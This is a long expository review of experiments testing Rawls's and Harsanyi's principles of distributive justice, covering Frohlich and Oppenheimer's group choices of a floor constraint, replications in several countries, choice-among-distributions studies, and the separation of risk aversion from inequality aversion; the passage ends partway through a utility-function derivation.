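The practice problems made the highest average more popular, but the discussion more than reversed this gain. Between the ranking before the discussion and the one after the vote, 93 students changed their first choice. The floor constraint gained 65 supporters and lost 14, while more than half of those who had favoured the highest floor abandoned it. The students also became surer of their rankings. In the groups where the experimenters imposed a floor constraint without discussion, the number of students who ranked it first was 25 of 50 both before and after the announcement.

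Frohlich and Oppenheimer take the changes as evidence that discussion behind a veil brings out impartial reasoning. The discussion clearly had an effect, but 57% of students already liked the floor constraint best after reading a few lines about each rule. A random group of five of these students would have included at least three supporters of the floor constraint about 63% of the time. Groups that followed their initial majority would therefore have chosen the same rule in most cases, and discussion is needed to explain only the rest.

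All five members personally preferred the rule they had voted for in only 20 of the 76 groups that agreed unanimously. In the others, at least one person compromised. The authors accept this and point out that Rawls did not expect a unanimous agreement to reflect identical preferences either. But the compromises make it harder to tell persuasion from giving way, since a minority member who moved to the floor constraint might have heard a good argument or might just have wanted to settle.

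### Working under the rule

A rule that looks fair to people who do not know their place in the distribution may look unfair once they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people are entitled to what they earn and that redistributing it to fit a pattern violates their rights. If participants agreed, those who paid for the floor would come to resent it, and those below it would have little reason to work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested for these effects in 28 of the 98 sessions.

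These participants learned that their income would depend on how well they did at a task, but not what the task was. The veil therefore hid their earning ability rather than the result of a lottery. To save time, the experimenters left out the four practice choices. Thirteen groups chose a rule unanimously and five by majority. The experimenters imposed a floor constraint of $9,900, the average floor in the sessions without work, on the other ten.

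Participants looked for spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, whose prose Frohlich and Oppenheimer call arduous even without the mistakes. Each passage contained about twenty. A participant earned 25 cents for each of the first four corrections, $1.50 for each of the next four and $3 for each one after that. Each dollar counted as $8,320 of yearly income, so ten corrections earned $13, or a notional salary of $108,160. The experimenters then taxed income above the floor at a single rate, just high enough to bring everyone below the floor up to it. There were three rounds of work, pay and redistribution.

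The imposed floor was worth about $1.19 a round. Four corrections earned $1.00, so anyone who made four or fewer took home the same amount. A participant who expected to find no more than four mistakes had no financial reason to look for any.

Support for the floor constraint held up, with 68 of 105 participants ranking it first before the work and 66 afterwards. Average satisfaction with the rule, on a five-point scale, was 3.80 before the first round and 3.85 after the last. Of the 101 people whose answers the researchers could track throughout, 21 ended up more satisfied and 18 less. Net taxpayers finished slightly more satisfied than net recipients (4.00 compared with 3.71), but the difference was not significant.

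Participants who had chosen their own rule were more satisfied at the start than those who had not (an average rating of 3.94 compared with 3.33). By the end the gap had narrowed (3.90 compared with 3.60). Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that people came to like the imposed rule as they lived with it. But only 15 people with an imposed rule answered at the start, compared with 42 at the end, so part of the increase may reflect who answered.

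The largest differences were in output, which the authors measured as the average number of mistakes corrected.

| | Chosen rule, first round | Chosen rule, last round | Imposed rule, first round | Imposed rule, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.82 | 7.02 | 5.70 | 6.02 |
| Net taxpayers | 7.51 | 8.32 | 7.52 | 8.17 |
| Net recipients | 3.66 | 5.42 | 3.20 | 3.05 |

Taxpayers in both sets of groups made slightly more corrections by the last round. Recipients in groups that had chosen their rule increased their output by almost half, whereas recipients under an imposed rule slightly reduced theirs. Both sets had the same amount of practice, so practice alone cannot explain this difference. Agreement with the rule also seemed to matter. In a subset of 100 participants, those who preferred the rule in force rose from 5.42 corrections to 6.92, while those who preferred another rule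 fell from 5.24 to 5.03.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that people who help choose a redistributive rule feel committed to it and try to do their share of the work. In a pilot session, one participant failed to find any spelling mistakes. At the start of the next round, a high earner who was subsidising this participant put down the pencil and stared. After about a minute, it became clear that the poor speller was trying hard, and the high earner went back to work "feverishly".

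The design cannot separate the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of discussing it, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer admit, because the groups with an imposed rule had no discussion. They reply that if discussion had merely created group spirit, output would have differed in the first round, but it was almost the same. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because group spirit might affect recipients only after they have seen their earnings and learned that others are paying for them. The significance tests also treat participants as independent, although people who had spent half an hour arguing in the same group were not. The most important contrast rests on few people, since the ten imposed groups contained only 21 net recipients.

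Even with these reservations, the result goes against the prediction that a guaranteed floor would make people stop working or turn taxpayers against the rule. It is weaker evidence about whether such a rule would last, because the work took only a few minutes a round, nobody had to invest in a skill, and the five people in a group could see how hard the others were trying. Frohlich and Oppenheimer mention these limits and add that communes and cooperative enterprises with similar arrangements have sometimes succeeded, but perhaps not for long.

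### What the authors claim and what they concede

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue from all these tests that the floor constraint has a claim to be a valid principle of distributive justice. Diverse students agreed on it, their backgrounds did not predict the choice, discussion strengthened their support, and they continued to support it after paying or receiving transfers. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also conclude that the predictions that people would choose the difference principle or the highest average were wrong. They suspect that Western democracies contain a hidden consensus in favour of a floor. In their view, disputes over welfare persist partly because voters know their own interests, take little part in the decision and know little about how poor people live.

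Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that their laboratory fell far short of the ideal. Students come disproportionately from better-off families and may not expect ever to be at the bottom. The sums at stake, around $40 for a few hours, are tiny compared with a lifetime's income. Some groups talked mainly about the money they might take home, while others alternated between that and society as a whole. The experimenters knew what they were testing and may have given unintended hints, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer say they had informally expected groups to combine a floor with a range constraint and so had no reason to favour a floor alone. They also do not know whether participants would have chosen differently if they had worked before choosing a rule.

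Some of these concerns matter more for the authors' positive claim than for their negative one. If comfortable students underestimate their chances of being poor, they will set floors too low and give too little support to the highest floor, which would make the rejection of Rawls's principle look stronger than it should. The authors reply that the students' income expectations did not significantly predict their preferences. Their correlations are weak, but not all of them support this, and a comparison among students could not reveal a bias that nearly all students share. The authors ask whether the working poor, welfare recipients, successful entrepreneurs or people in non-Western cultures would reach the same agreement, and say the only way to find out is to run the experiment with them.

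## Repeating the group experiment in other countries and with other people

Other researchers have repeated the group experiment in Asia, Europe and the United States. Some followed the original procedure closely, while others changed the voting rule, the source of the income or the make-up of the groups.

### Poland

Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa ran the first repetition, using Polish students, and reported it in *Principles of Distributive Justice* (1991). Frohlich and Oppenheimer counted these sessions among their own 98, so they are not additional evidence for the 78% of groups that chose a floor constraint. They do test whether the result depended on politics, since Poland had a communist government at the time, Manitoba had the only socialist government in North America, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States.

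Of the twelve Polish groups that agreed on a rule, nine chose a floor constraint, two a range constraint and one the highest average. Individual students also ranked the floor constraint highest and Rawls's rule lowest. Seven other Polish groups failed to agree, and they were the only groups in the original series to do so.

Seven of 19 groups could not agree, although most students liked the same rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute this to the organisers' mistake of calling the vote after five minutes and stopping at the first impasse. Their explanation is plausible because no group with unlimited time failed to agree. The unanimity in North America therefore depended partly on giving people time to persuade one another or give way.

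The Polish groups also set much higher floors, with a mean of $19,733 and a median of $21,600, roughly twice the North American figures. In the sample table that illustrated the rules, no distribution had a floor above $15,000, so a group that asked for $21,600 would have received the distribution with the highest floor, as if it had chosen Rawls's rule. At least five of the nine Polish groups asked for that much or more. They may not have intended this result, since they could not see the distributions on offer when they chose, but their choices were closer to maximizing the floor than the name of their rule suggests.

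The link between a group's sympathy for redistribution and its floor looked steeper in Poland than in North America, but the Polish estimate rests on only eight groups. This sympathy did not explain the whole gap between the countries, because a group's location still helped predict its floor. The Polish students were also more likely to think that luck determines lifetime income. That belief might make a generous floor more attractive, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no effect of the students' backgrounds on the floors beyond the effects of location and attitudes to redistribution.

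### Korea, the Philippines and India

Three later studies also required unanimous agreement. In 1991 Bond and Park published an experiment with participants in Korea and the United States. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, the economists Teng, Wang and Yang review experiments behind a veil of ignorance, including this one, and conclude that overall they did not support the difference principle.

In *A Fair Share*, Jackson and Hill (1995) ran the experiment with university students to compare them with the American and Polish students. Their participants agreed on rules but gave little support to maximizing the floor. They were less confident than the Americans and changed their minds as the experiment went on. This difference matters because Frohlich and Oppenheimer had taken their students' growing confidence as a sign that discussion brings out impartial reasoning. Jackson and Hill concluded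 that people's ideas of justice are too complex to reduce to a single simple principle.

dela Cruz-Doña and Martina (2000), in *Diverse Groups Agreeing on a System of Justice in Distribution*, asked whether members of a diverse community in the Philippines could agree, unanimously or nearly so, on how to redistribute what they had. They started from a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no procedure can always combine people's rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. This suggests that agreement should be hard to reach. The two researchers reconsidered Arrow's conditions for people who face risks they cannot fully insure against, and offered the Philippine groups as evidence that diverse people can agree. This tests the first half of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's result, that unanimity is possible, more directly than it tests which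 rule people prefer.

Angry Bear's *Rawls Part III* (2003), a post on an economics blog, reports that students in a study in India consistently gave up some of both the average and the highest income to raise the lowest, but much less than Rawls would have. This fits the pattern, though a blog summary is weak evidence.

### Inherited income in Germany

In the original experiments, a lottery or a short task determined people's incomes. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) asked what people would choose if income depended partly on the past, as it does when families pass on their wealth or poverty. They suspected that people accept unequal incomes as a reward for effort and would accept them less readily when effort explained only part of the difference.

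They ran three sessions in Germany with 34 students, in one group of 16 and two of nine. Each group chose by majority vote among four tables of incomes, labelled A to D, rather than among named rules. Each table had a place for every member. Table A was the most unequal, and D gave everyone the same income.

Each session had two rounds. In each round, the group discussed the schemes for up to half an hour and voted. Members then either solved multiplication problems for 90 seconds or worked on a crossword for five minutes, and their ranking determined who got which income. In the second round, the new ranking determined only 20% of a person's income, and the other 80% carried over from the first round.

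All three groups chose D in the first round and A in the second. This looks like a complete reversal, but the first vote mattered far more. If Y₁ is a person's income from the first round and Y₂ the income that the second scheme assigned them, their total was

Y₁ + 0.8 × Y₁ + 0.2 × Y₂ = 1.8 × Y₁ + 0.2 × Y₂

A group that chose D in the first vote and A in the second therefore divided 90% of its income equally and the remaining 10% according to performance. Wolf and Lenger describe the two votes as a "package deal", in which participants accepted stark inequality once everyone had a high guaranteed income. In interviews, students said they had not known where they would end up and had thought about the different positions.

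This result is much more egalitarian than that of any site in the original series, and Wolf and Lenger think it comes close to the difference principle. But they ran no comparison groups without inherited income, so they cannot tell whether inheritance caused it. The students may have been more egalitarian already, or they may have reacted to seeing an equal division listed as an option. The switch to A is also hard to interpret, because by the second round students knew how well they had done in the first, so the veil had partly lifted, and very little money was still at stake.

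First-round scores were related to second-round votes, but the relationship was only just significant, and the scores of those who voted for A and those who voted for D did not differ significantly. Students averaged 19.48 points under the equal scheme and 20.58 under the unequal one, which was not a significant difference either. Equal pay did not noticeably reduce their effort, but the unequal scheme always came second, when students had had some practice and only a tenth of their income was at stake.

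### Gender and the voting rule in the United States

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *The Deliberative Justice Project*, ran the largest repetition. They recruited students and other residents around a small university in the northeastern United States and a large one in the west. Participants were aged 18 to 78, with an average age of just under 28. The analyses cover 470 people in 94 five-person groups that held a discussion.

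The researchers were more interested in the group discussion than in Rawls's theory. They varied the number of women in a group from none to five, and rolled a die before each session to decide whether the group would need a unanimous vote or only a majority. Each participant wore a microphone so that software could measure how long they spoke.

The procedure otherwise resembled Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions with paid work, including the spelling task, and discussions again averaged about 25 minutes. Groups had up to four rounds of voting to settle on a rule. The option of "no taxes or redistribution" replaced maximizing the average.

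In the five-person groups, an equal share of the talking would have been 20%, but individual shares ranged from 1% to 58%. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, a companion study of the same 470 people, looks at what they talked about. Women mentioned children and the poor more often than men did, and men mentioned salaries more often. Under majority rule, women talked more about children, families, the poor and the needy when their group included more women, but under unanimity the number of women made almost no difference. This may be because a minority can be outvoted under majority rule, whereas under unanimity it has a veto and its members need fewer allies to feel that speaking up is worthwhile.

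A similar pattern appeared in the guaranteed minimum that the mixed groups chose:

| Estimated effect on the minimum income | Majority rule (31 groups) | Unanimity (33 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the majority | +$3,578 | +$87 |
| Liberals in the majority | +$42 | +$8,296 |

These estimates adjust for the site. Under majority rule, groups with three or four women set higher minimums than groups with one or two. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the direction they predicted, and the gap would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. The statistical evidence for the effect of liberals under unanimity is stronger. That effect concerns people who described themselves as liberal. In the original experiments, general ideology was only weakly related to the minimums groups set, and support for redistribution was a better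 predictor. Neither estimate is precise, because there were only about 30 groups under each voting rule.

Few participants favoured Rawls's rule of maximizing the floor. Before the discussion, 11% ranked it first and 16% ranked no redistribution first, so nearly three-quarters preferred a floor constraint or a range constraint. The floor constraint had an average rank of 1.59 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The proportions ranking each rule first were close to those in the original experiments, where 10% of students initially ranked maximizing the floor first.

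Groups chose minimums ranging from nothing to $50,000, with an average of $27,074. American prices roughly doubled between the late 1980s and 2012, so the average was worth about $14,000 in the money of the original experiments. This was somewhat more than the earlier North American groups chose, but well below the Polish figure.

### What recurs and what varies

| Study | Participants | Vote | Result |
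|---|---|---|---|
| Lissowski and colleagues | Polish students, 19 groups | Unanimous, after five minutes | Floor constraint 9, range constraint 2, highest average 1, no agreement 7 |
| Bond and Park | Korea and the United States | Unanimous | Part of a group of studies that gave the difference principle little support |
| Jackson and Hill | University students | Unanimous | Agreement, with little support for the highest floor |
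| dela Cruz-Doña and Martina | Diverse groups in the Philippines | Unanimous | Evidence that agreement is possible |
| Wolf and Lenger | German students, 3 groups | Majority | Equal incomes first, then the most unequal scheme |
| Karpowitz and colleagues | US students and other residents, 94 groups | Unanimous or majority | Average minimum of $27,074; 11% of individuals ranked the highest floor first |

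When researchers offered the named rules, participants in different countries and under different voting procedures generally wanted to protect the poorest without considering only the lowest income. The German groups were a partial exception because they divided nearly all the money equally, though they still left some room for unequal rewards.

The level of the floor varies much more than the preference for having one. It depended on the country, the group's political attitudes and perhaps, when a majority could decide, the number of women present. Groups that agree on having a floor can therefore still disagree widely about how much the better-off should give up.

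Most of the participants were students, including those in Poland and Germany. The American run is the main exception, but its participants were still young on average. Nobody recruited the welfare recipients or successful entrepreneurs whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer had in mind. There is especially little evidence from poorer countries.

Drawing the lowest position was also fairly harmless in the repetitions, since it meant going home with a little less money. Teng and colleagues tried to make it matter more in a Taiwanese experiment where people chose individually rather than in groups. Each person picked one of 13 ways to divide money between two people without knowing which share they would get. The options included 240 for one and nothing for the other, and an even split of 80 each, which made the lowest share as large as possible.

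Both people then did a task in which they earned 30 for each slider they moved to the exact middle of a line. A numerical scale on the screen made the task much easier. In one version, only people who had received at least 75 from the division could see the scale, which stood for Rawls's primary goods, the things people need whatever their plans. A clear majority in that version chose the even split. When the threshold was 35, which less equal divisions also met, more than a third still chose the even split.

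Teng and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's claim that people will maximize the floor when falling below it would mean losing something they need. But the experiment does not distinguish Rawls's prediction from Harsanyi's. The most unequal division gave each person an expected 120, compared with a certain 80 from the even split. Anyone who expected the scale to help them complete at least three more sliders could still earn more on average from the even split, and so would have chosen it even if they cared only about expected earnings.

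## Choosing a named rule versus choosing among distributions

Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked people to choose a rule and then used that rule to pick a distribution. Other researchers show people several distributions, record which ones they prefer, and infer the rule behind those preferences. The two methods can identify different rules for the same person.

A vote for a low floor can lead to the same distribution as a vote for the highest average. It is just as hard to work backwards from a distribution to a rule. Suppose somebody never reads about any rules and simply picks distribution 3 from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sample table, with its average of $19,850 and its lowest income of $14,000. That choice fits a floor constraint of $14,000 and a range constraint of $17,000. It also fits a rule that the booklet did not offer, which gives each distribution a score:

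score = a × lowest income + (1 − a) × average income

If a is 1, this rule maximizes the floor, and if a is 0, it maximizes the average. In the sample table, any value of a between about 0.31 and 0.64 leads to distribution 3. To distinguish someone who follows this rule from someone who believes in a $14,000 floor, a researcher would need a different menu. If the menu included a distribution with a lowest income of $11,000 and an average of $24,000, someone with an a of 0.5 would switch to it, but the believer in the floor would not.

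Behind a veil, the choice also depends on how much people dislike gambling with their own income. For this reason, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2018), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, argue that a single veiled choice reveals very little about how someone weighs equality against total wealth. Choices among distributions are therefore no cleaner as evidence than votes for rules, but the two methods are open to different errors, so each is a useful check on the other.

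### Rules inferred from ratings

Mitchell, Tetlock, Mellers and Ordóñez (1993) asked participants to advise an imaginary society by ranking income distributions that traded equality against efficiency, meaning a higher average income. They also varied how far effort and ability, rather than luck, explained people's incomes. *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reports that participants tended to prefer equality when luck mostly determined incomes, and that a significant number ranked the distributions as maximin would. Michelbach and colleagues doubt that these people were following maximin, because the experiment measured inequality by the absolute gap between income groups. On that measure, someone who simply likes equality may make the same choices as someone following maximin.

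Michelbach and colleagues designed their own experiment to separate the two. They asked 667 students at two Texas universities to rate nine distributions from 0 ("very bad") to 10 ("very good") as outside observers who would never belong to the society, so there was no veil and the students had nothing at stake. A chart for each distribution showed the average income of each fifth of the population. The overall average was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest. In the most revealing comparison, one society was slightly more equal, but the other was much richer and its poorest fifth earned more, so a strict egalitarian would prefer the first and a follower of Rawls the second.

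The researchers used six such comparisons to sort participants into types, and could classify 76% of them. Of those classified, 18% (about 14% of all participants) rated the distributions as maximin requires. Most of the others cared about both equality and efficiency, in varying proportions, and did not give priority to the poorest.

The 18% maximin share depends partly on how the researchers sorted people. They counted tied ratings as fitting a type and checked for maximin last, so they put anyone whose ratings also fitted another type in that other group. Stricter criteria reduced the proportion of people they could classify to 60%, and 17% of those classified were in the maximin group.

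Michelbach and colleagues also looked at how each type rated the three most unequal distributions, where the poorest fifth earned least. The maximin group gave them a combined 4.9 points out of 30, compared with 16.8 from the people who cared most about efficiency. The researchers suggest that the maximin group may have been acting for Rawls's reasons. But moderate egalitarians gave the same distributions 5.9 points, which was not significantly different from the maximin group's rating. Anyone who dislikes inequality would be expected to rate very unequal societies low.

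### The same twelve distributions in different roles

*Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding* (Traub, Seidl and colleagues, 2003) compared people's choices with ten standards of behaviour. Participants ranked twelve income distributions in two roles, as someone who would receive one of the incomes and as an umpire who would not. In one scenario they knew the odds of each income, and in the other they did not.

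When the odds were unknown, people were on average less averse to inequality as umpires than when their own income was at stake. About half were less averse as umpires, a quarter were more averse and a quarter did not change. When the odds were known, *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding* reports that people were on average more averse to inequality as umpires. One possible explanation is that unknown odds make people cautious about their own income, as one would expect from Rawls's argument. But few were cautious enough to follow maximin. Teng and colleagues estimate that 9% behaved in line with the difference principle.

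A follow-up by Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, gave each of 252 students in Hannover only one role. Every student ranked the same twelve cards from best to worst. Each card showed five incomes, and the students did not yet know which income would apply to whom. The experimenters then drew two cards at random and based the payments on the one the relevant student had ranked higher, at one euro for every thousand on the card.

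Seven of the cards had the same average income, €30,000, and differed only in how widely incomes were spread. One of them gave everybody €30,000. A person who cared only about reducing spread would rank that card first and the most unequal one last. The table shows the correlation between this hypothetical ranking and the students' average ranking in each version. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

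| Version | Whose pay the student's ranking decided | Correlation with the spread-averse ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Their own | 0.96 |
| Individual choice | Their own | 0.79 |
| Planner with a stake | Their own and four other people's | −0.02 |
| Planner without a stake | Five other people's | 0.59 |

The planner with a stake is closest to the chooser in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, since both choose one distribution for a group and then receive a share of it. Yet students in this role ranked the perfectly equal card significantly lower than students in the other versions did. The equal card has the highest minimum income among cards with the same average, so maximizing the floor would have put it first without lowering the average. Traub and colleagues suggest that the planners wanted a distribution fair enough to avoid protest but uneven enough to let them end up with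 more than the others. The planners also ranked the only card with an income of zero significantly lower than students did in the individual-choice version and in the version without a stake. Their dislike of both extremes fits the popularity of a guaranteed floor better than it fits maximin.

The same experiment shows that people make mistakes when they rank distributions. On some pairs of cards, the lowest income on one card was at least as high as the highest income on the other. Students preferred the poorer card between 8% and 20% of the time, depending on the version, which the researchers attribute mainly to error. Anyone who infers principles from choices can mistake such errors for principles.

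### A menu with a compromise on it

People often prefer a middle option because it is in the middle, and a floor constraint looks like a sensible compromise between the two pure rules. A critic could therefore say that the experimenters produced the result by choosing which rules to offer.

A liking for middle options might have helped both compromises on the menu, but it does not explain why groups chose the floor constraint nine times as often as the range constraint. The floor constraint also remained the favourite when Karpowitz and colleagues changed one of the extreme options.

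The menu may still have made maximin look less popular than it is. When people have to choose between helping the worst-off and improving the total, with no option in between, many more help the worst-off. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants chose between giving one person a larger share of some harm and spreading it over a group, which increased the total. They spread it on 59% of trials, and on average accepted about 68 extra seconds of harm to spare the individual. They were judging harm to others, not their own income behind a veil, so the figure is not directly comparable with the low support for maximin in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups. But it suggests that some people who prefer a floor constraint to maximin would accept maximin if the only alternative were to ignore the poorest.

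### Who fills in the floor

Individuals ranked the floor constraint without naming a figure, so it could attract people who disagreed about how much protection they wanted.

Michelbach and colleagues provide a rough test of whether people apply a floor when someone else supplies the number. They gave some participants a poverty line of $10,000 and others one of $15,000. In the three most unequal distributions, the poorest fifth earned between these two amounts. Someone applying a strict floor at the poverty line would have accepted these distributions under the lower line and rejected them under the higher one.

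The ratings moved much less than that. With the higher line, women's combined rating of the three distributions fell by an estimated 3.2 points out of 30. White men's fell by an estimated 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the ratings had little room to fall. Even with the $10,000 line, 42% of participants gave the richest of the three distributions a 0 or a 1. Participants also had no part in setting the poverty line, and may not have regarded it as the right minimum.

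Still, this is the clearest case in which people's judgments of distributions don't match the rule they endorse. Most people who read a description of a floor constraint like it, but a stated minimum only modestly affects how people rate societies that fall short of it. The charts seem to have led them to react to overall inequality instead. Their support for the rule may reflect a general concern for the poor more than a commitment to a particular threshold.

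### Descriptions that steer

The booklet's explanation of Rawls's difference principle may have made it unappealing to some people. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the wording, they left the descriptions of the rules as they were. A fair test would give some groups a more attractive description of the difference principle.

When subjects choose among distributions, experimenters don't have to describe rules, but wording is still a problem. *Biases in choices about fairness* points out that "2% of society lives in poverty" describes inequality and "you have a 2% chance of poverty" describes risk, although the two are equivalent behind a veil.

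In an experiment by Traub and colleagues, students ranked twelve cards differently depending on whether the numbers on them were described as lottery prizes or as incomes in a society. The numbers and payments were the same in both versions, but the correlation between the two average rankings was only 0.65. Students who ranked incomes for themselves agreed more closely (0.94) with students who ranked incomes for other people and had nothing at stake. Calling the numbers incomes seems to have made students judge them as a planner would, even though each student's ranking affected only their own pay. Some of the gap may come from differences between the groups, because the experimenters ran the lottery version a year later with different students.

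Choices also depend on what a description leaves out. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's distributions did not specify why some classes earned more than others, and the students filled the gap with their own ideas about work and reward. Michelbach and colleagues told participants that effort and ability explained 10%, 50% or 90% of income differences. With each step up, white participants became more willing to give up equality for a higher average. Among white men, the estimated shift was about three points on a scale from −30 (strongest preference for efficiency) to 30 (strongest preference for equality). Minority participants did not respond to this information. They also gave lower estimates of how far effort and ability explain incomes in the United States, so Michelbach and colleagues suggest that these participants may have doubted the claim. If beliefs about merit influence judgments in this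 way, a vote for a rule may partly reflect the voter's assumptions about how people get rich.

### Groups, individuals and the first majority

Michelbach and colleagues contrast their 18% with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding that only 1% of groups maximized the floor, and treat the results as contradictory. But one figure counts individuals and the other counts groups that had to agree. The individual figures are much closer:

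| Study | What people did | Share choosing or matching maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Ranked four named rules, at the start | 10% |
| Karpowitz and colleagues | Ranked four named rules, before discussion | 11% |
| Michelbach and colleagues | Rated nine distributions | 18% of those classified, about 14% of all |
| Traub and colleagues | Ranked twelve distributions | 9% |
| Teng and colleagues | Chose one of 13 divisions of money | 14% |

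(The last figure comes from the version of Teng and colleagues' experiment in which the division had no effect on the later task.)

A principle favoured by a small minority of individuals will rarely have majority support in a small group. If 10% of people favour maximin, a random group of five has about a 0.9% chance of containing three or more of them. On average, fewer than one of 81 groups would then have a maximin majority, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer observed one maximin group. Even if 18% of people favoured it, only about 4% of groups would have such a majority. The group result therefore does not show that people turn against maximin behind a veil, nor do the individual results show that Frohlich and Oppenheimer missed widespread support for it.

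The same arithmetic favours the floor constraint, which most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students ranked first before any discussion. The need for unanimity may also favour it, since a rule nobody hates is easier to agree on than one with strong supporters and opponents. The cost of failing to agree could matter too. Teng and colleagues describe an experiment by Herne and Suojanen (2004) in which 60% of participants followed the difference principle when they had no veil and failure to agree was very costly, while few did so behind a veil. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups lost only their say in the outcome if they failed to agree, so pressure to settle is less likely to explain their result.

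### Attention to the worst-off

Psychologists have found signs of concern for the poorest in people who do not choose maximin. Kameda and colleagues (2016) had participants divide payoffs among three other people and choose a lottery for themselves. *Economics of the community mechanism*, which summarises the experiment, reports that the two sets of choices closely matched. Those who chose maximin for others often chose the lottery with the highest minimum payoff for themselves, while those who favoured the largest total took riskier and more profitable lotteries.

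Both kinds of participant tended to look at the lowest payoff in both tasks. When they did, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region associated with taking another person's perspective, became more active. Nobody had told the participants to imagine themselves behind a veil. Kameda and colleagues conjecture that people think about the worst position by imagining themselves in it, whether it is someone else's or one they might end up in themselves. The brain data fit this idea but do not prove it, since the region may be active for other reasons.

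*Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* used mouse tracking to look for the same concern in how people reach a decision. The experiment recorded participants' hand movements while they allocated money to others, on the assumption that the cursor's path reveals which considerations influence the choice. 73% of the time, participants chose options that did not maximize the total. Differences in the lowest payoff also affected the cursor's path more strongly than differences in the spread of payoffs.

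The researchers then compared two formulas for predicting the choices. One subtracted a penalty for spread, like the rule based on the standard deviation that Rawls criticised. The other, which economists call quasi-maximin, combined the total with the lowest payoff, much like the score at the start of this section, and it fitted better. Participants seem to have disliked unequal divisions mainly because somebody got very little.

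This may explain why people reject maximin as a rule and still care so much about the worst-off. A person whose a is 0.4 always considers the poorest but will accept a small loss to them in return for a large enough gain to others. If the booklet offers no weighted rule, the floor constraint is the closest option. But attention to the lowest payoff is weak evidence for any principle, because people may check the worst case first as useful information and then decide on other grounds.

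Discussion seems to strengthen this focus on the least well-off. Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) found that talking in groups drew more attention to them and changed people's attitudes in ways that were more coherent and lasted longer. This supports Frohlich and Oppenheimer's view that discussion does more than let the majority get its way, although in their own sessions it did not turn people into followers of Rawls.

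### Small stakes

Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed how large the stakes felt, but not how much depended on them. The Taiwanese slider experiment went a little further, because people who received a low share of the money could also lose access to a numerical scale that helped them earn more. Support for the even split nearly quadrupled when the scale required a share of at least 75, from 10 of 70 people (14%) with no threshold to 33 of 61 (54%). The scale raised the average number of completed sliders from 5.6 to 12.7, a gain worth about 220 units (roughly $2.50), nearly as much as the largest share of the money on offer. These stakes were still tiny, so the experiment does not show what people would choose if their whole lives depended on it.

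Teng and colleagues also estimated each person's attitude to risk from a separate set of lotteries. By that estimate, 22 of the 33 people who chose the even split under the higher threshold were also maximizing their expected utility. Only two of the 51 participants with usable data refused all risk. Most of those who appeared to follow Rawls could therefore have been following Harsanyi's reasoning, with an ordinary dislike of risk.

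In a later experiment, the researchers removed the thresholds and had people divide the tool directly. Participants no longer saw a scale, but some could stop a few points from the middle of the line and still be paid. The most unequal division gave one person a margin of six points and the other none, while the even division gave each person two. When the division affected only the margins, 14 of 40 people (35%) chose the even option. Of the 38 people who divided money, 8 (21%) did. The difference was only marginally significant in a one-sided test.

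The order of the questions had a larger effect. Of the 38 people who divided money first, 25 (66%) chose the even option when they then divided the margins, nearly twice the proportion among those who began with the margins. A researcher inferring a rule from the margin choices alone would have classified about two-thirds of the first group and a third of the second as followers of the difference principle, although both groups faced the same options.

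## Telling dislike of risk from dislike of inequality

Someone choosing behind a veil of ignorance may pick an equal distribution out of risk aversion, inequality aversion, or both. Risk aversion is the willingness to give up expected income to make one's own income less uncertain, in this case to insure against landing in a bad position. Inequality aversion is the willingness to give up income to reduce the differences between people, even when one's own income is certain. A veiled stakeholder will receive one of the shares but does not yet know which. Either motive can lead such a person to the same choice, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the choice alone.

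Whether subjects dislike risk or inequality matters for the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Harsanyi's chooser can favour fairly equal distributions out of caution alone, so a preference for equal distributions counts against his account only if it is stronger than caution explains. A taste for equality would not show that Rawls was right either, because he did not assume that the parties care how much other people have.

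### How cautious someone must be to choose maximin

Economists often describe caution with a utility function that has one adjustable number, r, the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

u(y) = y^(1 − r) / (1 − r) when r is not 1

u(y) = ln(y) when r = 1

Here y is income and ln is the natural logarithm. The coefficient r is the same at every income level, so a person who would risk a tenth of a small income on some gamble would also risk a tenth of a large one. When r is 0, utility rises linearly with income and only the average matters. The value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/y^r, so it falls faster as income rises when r is higher. An extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with $12,000 as to someone with $24,000 if r is 2, and 256 times as much if r is 8.

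To compare distributions, it helps to ask what certain income a person would like exactly as much as a random draw from each one. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for incomes y₁, y₂ and so on, this certain income is

C = [p₁ × y₁^(1 − r) + p₂ × y₂^(1 − r) + …]^(1 / (1 − r))

Maximin is what this formula gives in the limit. Let m be the lowest income and p its probability. For r above 1, taking m out of the bracket gives

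C = m × [p + p₂ × (m/y₂)^(r − 1) + p₃ × (m/y₃)^(r − 1) + …]^(−1 / (r − 1))

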